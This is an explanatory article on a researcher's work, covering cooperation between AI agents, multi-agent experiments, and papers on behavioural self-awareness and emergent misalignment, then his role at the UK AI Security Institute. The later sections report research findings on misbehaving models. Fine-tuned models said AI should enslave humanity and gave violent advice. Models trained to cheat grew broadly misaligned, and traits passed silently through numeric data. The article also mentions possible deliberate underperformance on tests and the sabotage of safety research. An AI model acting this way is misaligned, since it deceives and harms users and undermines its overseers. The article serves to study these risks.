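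Agents answer such questions using rules of thumb that have helped them predict real mathematical facts. Two agents could predict those facts equally well with different rules, and the rules may disagree about cases that never occur. Soto called evidential correlations subjective in this sense. An agent that is wrong about arithmetic will eventually find out, but it faces much less pressure to correct its beliefs about what would have happened otherwise.

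This could prevent cooperation that both sides want. Suppose Alice decides against making a commitment because she predicts that Bob would react badly, while Bob believes he would have reciprocated. Neither prediction is tested, so neither agent learns anything, and the same thing can happen again. Talking may not help. If Alice announces, "If you say coconut, I will Cooperate", Bob still has to judge what a program that prints this sentence will do if he says the word, and his rules may give a different answer from hers.

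Soto considered several remedies. Agents could occasionally cooperate at random to find out how others respond, but this might disrupt cooperation that already works. They could agree to cooperate whenever they can prove that the other will, but each would first have to predict whether adopting that rule is wise, which requires the same kind of guess. He was confident that the problem exists but left open how serious it is. Agents that deal with many partners will have some of their predictions tested, and agents whose rules agree may gain more from cooperation. The problem is harder to avoid between distant civilisations, which never observe each other's responses.

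A commenter suggested that agents could coordinate through a shared contract, a computation whose result they both commit to follow before knowing it. They would then need to understand the contract but not each other, which makes the prediction easier. Each agent must still estimate whether the other will adopt the contract, so part of Soto's problem remains.

A few days later, he proposed a way to settle such disagreements. He imagined two allies who want a third agent to do something but disagree about how strongly their choice is linked to that agent's. They might be researchers deciding whether to use a few resources to make paperclips, in the hope that a distant AI that values only paperclips will use a few on human happiness. The allies could look for another action they agree on, or average their probabilities. Soto preferred to test the rules of thumb behind those probabilities on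 mathematical questions that do have answers. The allies would then trust the rules with the better record.

He described this in terms of logical inductors, whose probabilities come from a market in which simple programs, called traders, bet on mathematical statements. One method is to take the most successful traders from each ally's market and combine their bets. A more thorough method, which takes more computation, is to run a single market from the start with all the traders and everything either ally has observed. This exposes traders that did well only because their rivals bet badly.

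Both methods assume that rules that predict facts well will also judge cases that never happen well. Soto accepted this assumption and thought it was the best anyone could hope for. He also noted that a market that runs longer may incorporate the facts that an updateless agent wants to ignore. The proposal suits allies who can share their reasoning, but rivals may want to keep theirs private.

A commenter asked for a worked example with two identical players in a prisoner's dilemma. Soto replied that he had chosen a third agent to keep the case simple, because two players facing each other estimate slightly different things. The commenter also compared the work to Caspar Oesterheld's on decision markets. Soto agreed that the two were similar, and said Oesterheld's traders handle decisions as well as beliefs, while his handle only beliefs.

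### The case for multi-agent experiments

On 1 August 2024, Soto argued that researchers should run experiments on large populations of interacting AI agents. He reasoned that AI could reduce people's control over society in two steps. Developers first introduce agents with certain properties into certain positions, and the agents then interact with each other and everything else. Alignment researchers had mostly studied the first step, and he thought they should also try to understand the second.

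He listed three conditions for this work to matter. A single AI must not quickly overtake all others, people must be able to align individual systems well enough, and intelligent AI systems must not solve their coordination problems on their own. For the last condition, he estimated a 65% chance that sufficiently intelligent, aligned systems would not automatically solve catastrophic conflict. In support of the first, a commenter cited a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that gave only a 45% chance that one AI system would account for more than half of world economic output within five years of the first transformative AI.

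Soto proposed putting language-model agents into open-ended simulated societies and varying one feature at a time. Researchers could test whether agents that make mistakes do better when their commitments are more credible or their reasoning is more transparent. They could also test which change to an individual agent most improves the welfare of the whole society, and whether it still helps if only a minority of agents have it. Other experiments might show which institutions prevent a few agents from gaining most of the power.

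He preferred experiments to pure theory because some effects appear only at scale and are missing from simple mathematical models. His example was armies, which have used war games for more than a century because game theory alone does not predict real conflicts well. Experiments could help theorists choose which effects to try to prove something about. They also have an advantage over simulations of human behaviour, because researchers can study the AI systems they are worried about directly.

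Soto's main concern was that results from short, simple experiments might not apply to the real world. Giving agents internet access would make an experiment more realistic but also more dangerous. Computing power would limit how many starting conditions researchers could try, and they would need AI to help evaluate the results. He acknowledged that the agents of 2024 were not yet good enough to provide the necessary evidence, but he wanted researchers to start building the tools and experience they would need later. He still considered this the most valuable additional work he knew of.

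The Center also turned towards experiments. In its *2025 Plans*, it assigned most of its research effort to work with language models, and one possible subject was how models behave in long interactions with each other.

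## What did he do in language-model research, and what is his role now?

In 2024, Soto called for experiments on populations of AI agents and began experimental work of his own, though on single language models. Evans's website lists Soto among the researchers he mentored, with the dates 2024 and 2025. In early 2025, Soto co-authored two papers, one on whether a model can describe behaviour it learned in training and the other showing that training on a narrow task can make a model broadly harmful. By April 2025 he had moved to the AI Security Institute.

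### Owain Evans's group

Evans directs Truthful AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California. He has a PhD from MIT and previously worked on AI alignment at the University of Oxford. Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, records a grant of $1,652,076 to the group when it was new, to evaluate whether AI models have dangerous capabilities. According to MATS's *Truthful AI*, the group's research subjects include deception and situational awareness, meaning what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. Jan Betley, the first author of both papers, was a software developer for more than a decade before he turned to AI safety in 2023.

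Much of the group's work is about out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion from its training data that no single example states. In one experiment that Evans lists, models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased. Other models, trained only on pairs of the form (x, f(x)), could write a definition of f and compute its inverse. But a model that has learned that Olaf Scholz was the ninth chancellor of Germany can't necessarily say who the ninth chancellor was.

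### Behavioural self-awareness

*Tell me about yourself*, the first paper with Soto as a co-author, applied this idea to a model's own behaviour. It appeared in January 2025 and was accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Soto is the third of six authors, but it is unclear which parts of the work he did.

In this paper, Betley and his co-authors tested whether a model can describe a habit it acquired through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The examples show the habit without naming it. They found that models could describe such habits, and called this ability behavioural self-awareness. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, later used three of the paper's tasks to study how the ability arises.

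One task trains a model to take risks, for example by choosing a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller but certain one. Another trains it to write insecure software, such as C programs that leak memory. The last is a game called Make Me Say, in which the model tries to get a conversation partner to say a secret word, such as "ring". The partner does not know about the game. The model wins only if it never says the word itself and the partner cannot work out the word.

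After training, the researchers question the model about itself. They may ask a risk-taking model to say in one word whether it prefers risk or safety, or to rate its appetite for risk from 0 to 100. They ask a coding model how secure its code is. The questions for Make Me Say are less direct, and the model might have to define the word it was trained to make the user say, or name a film with that word in its title. The score is the share of answers that the researchers classify as self-aware.

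Bozoukov and colleagues wanted to find the smallest change to a model that produces this ability. They used low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights as they are and train a small addition to them. If *W* is a weight matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns, and *x* is its input, the adapted output is

h = (W + (α/r)BA)x

*B* has *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows, and α is a scaling factor. Training therefore adjusts r(d + k) numbers instead of dk. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns and a rank *r* of 1, that means 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. At rank 1, *B* is a single column *b* and *A* is a single row *a*, so the formula becomes

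h = Wx + α(a·x)b

Such an adapter can only push the output along one fixed direction, *b*, by an amount that depends on the input.

A steering vector is an even simpler tool: researchers add the same vector to a model's internal activations for every input. Bozoukov and colleagues derived one from the main direction in which the adapter had changed the activations. They trained another directly to make the answers in the training set most probable. The table shows the share of self-aware answers for each method.

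| Method | Risky choices | Insecure code | Make Me Say, "ring" | Make Me Say, "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large adapter in all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Steering vector derived from the rank-1 adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Steering vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The rank-1 adapter matched the large one on risky choices and insecure code, but scored up to 12 percentage points lower on Make Me Say. These figures are for the best single layer in each task, which favours the small adapter. Even so, a single fixed vector could reproduce most of the effect.

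The researchers then looked for a general self-awareness direction that works across tasks, but did not find one. They trained separate copies of one model on risky choices and on insecure code. When they applied vectors from the risk task to the questions about code, only 18–22% of answers were self-aware. When they applied vectors from the code task to the questions about risk, 10–11% were. They also removed what the risk vectors shared with the code vectors, and the risk scores stayed at 92% or higher.

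They described the similarity between the two sets of vectors as near zero. The values ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. These are small, but some are farther from 0 than chance would normally produce between vectors with thousands of components. The removal test is better evidence that any overlap has little effect.

These results support the original finding, but they make it look less like introspection. If fine-tuning adds a constant push towards risk, that push could make a model choose gambles and also answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, without the model examining itself. This explanation is less obvious for Make Me Say, where the model learns never to say the word, although a push towards the subject of rings might be enough. Bozoukov and colleagues suggested that models may adopt a "self-aware persona" for each context rather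 than have a unified awareness. Asking the same models about other people's preferences could help test the constant-push explanation, because a general push towards risk should distort those answers too.

A model's ability to describe itself accurately matters for safety even if it involves no introspection. Bozoukov and colleagues warned that a model with this ability could deliberately underperform on tests, and that someone could easily induce the ability on purpose. It could also be useful, because developers could ask a model about habits they had accidentally given it.

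### Emergent misalignment

Soto also co-wrote *Emergent Misalignment*, a February 2025 preprint about what else changes in a model that learns to write insecure code. The machine-learning conference ICML chose it for an oral presentation, and *Nature* published it on 14 January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. Soto is sixth of eight authors on the preprint and sixth of nine in *Nature*. His own share of the work is again unclear.

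Betley and his co-authors fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. They used 6,000 synthetic examples, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time, according to a Japanese-language press summary from Nature Asia (2026). The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. One answer to a philosophical question was that AI should enslave humanity, and some of its other answers contained harmful or violent advice.

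The researchers called this emergent misalignment and found it in several other models, including Alibaba Cloud's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. An expert writing for Science Media Centre Spain put the maximum rate at half of the cases analysed. The 20% rate for GPT-4o does not measure how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers selected the questions.

In a May 2025 talk, Evans described models from *Emergent Misalignment* that expressed harmful views but still refused harmful requests. The models had not simply lost their safety training, since a model that had lost it would probably comply with such requests.

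The *Nature* paper did not establish how the behaviour spreads. It suggested that learning to act maliciously in one task reinforces a pattern that makes misaligned answers more likely in others. Another possible cause was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Some people suspected a "Waluigi effect", in which teaching a model to play a good character also makes the opposite character easy to bring out.

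Evans's group tested this idea on base models, which have not yet had that training. After fine-tuning on insecure code, base models tend to answer every question with more code, so the researchers had to put their questions in a special format. The base models showed the same misalignment, and Evans said they were more misaligned than assistant-trained models on the same test. The effect therefore does not require feedback training, although the experiment does not show what causes it.

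Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On Emergent Misalignment*, published the same week as the preprint, that the models were doing whatever seemed superficially worst. He called them "antinormative" and thought their evil was stereotypical rather than strategic. The published examples fit this, since a model with a secret plan against humanity would be unlikely to say that AI should enslave people. If he is right, this kind of misalignment should be easier to notice than deliberate deception. But he based his interpretation on a set of striking answers, and a model that behaves crudely in one setting can behave more carefully in another.

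His interpretation would also fit the later results on self-awareness, in which the vectors from insecure-code training rarely made a model describe itself as a risk-taker. If the training mainly encourages the kind of answers a villain would give, it should rarely have this effect, because risk-taking is not especially villainous.

Evans's group continued this work, but Soto was not a named author. In his May 2025 talk, Evans said the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o, based on then-unpublished results. *Thought Crime* (2025) studied the effect in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) found that models trained to cheat on harmless tasks also became misaligned in other ways. This suggests that removing dangerous material from the training data would not be enough to prevent the problem.

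The group also tried training data that contained no code. Evans described prompting a model to be evil, asking it for sequences of more or less random numbers, and fine-tuning on them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), members of the group and others reported that a model can pass its traits to another through simple numerical data. A person checking such data might see nothing wrong. These studies extend the original result but do not independently check it, because they come from the same group.

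### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the UK government's science and technology department. It studies what advanced AI systems can do, develops and tests ways to reduce their risks, and works with AI companies and other governments. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025.

Soto was a research scientist there in April 2025 and discussed best practice with leading AI companies and regulators, focusing on catastrophic risks from future systems, according to his biography for the Singapore Conference on AI. In his earlier jobs, he had mostly written for other researchers.

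The AI Security Institute can advise companies, but its influence depends heavily on their cooperation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical study of AI governance, notes that ministers created the Institute without legislation. If a company refuses to let it test a model before release, no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public. The Institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security as voluntary. Advisors in Soto's position therefore have to persuade companies to adopt safer practices.

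The same study criticises the Institute for narrowing its mandate from AI safety in general to national security. The Institute has continued to work on misaligned AI since its change of name. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced funding for 60 alignment research projects under a £27 million programme. That April it reported on tests of whether AI models would sabotage safety research. It also studies how to monitor AI agents that may be working against their users.

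Two publications from mid-2025 list Soto with the Institute as his affiliation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of the April conference, lists him as an individual contributor. He also co-authored *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper that recommends more research on checking models' written reasoning for signs that they intend to misbehave. Both had many contributors from companies, universities and other organisations, so they show little about his own work.

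Evans's website also lists Soto as a research scientist at the AI Security Institute, but its newest entries date from autumn 2025, so it is unclear whether he was still there in 2026. In October 2026, the Institute set out the technical practices it thought AI developers most urgently needed. These are close to what Soto was advising on in 2025, but the announcement does not name him.
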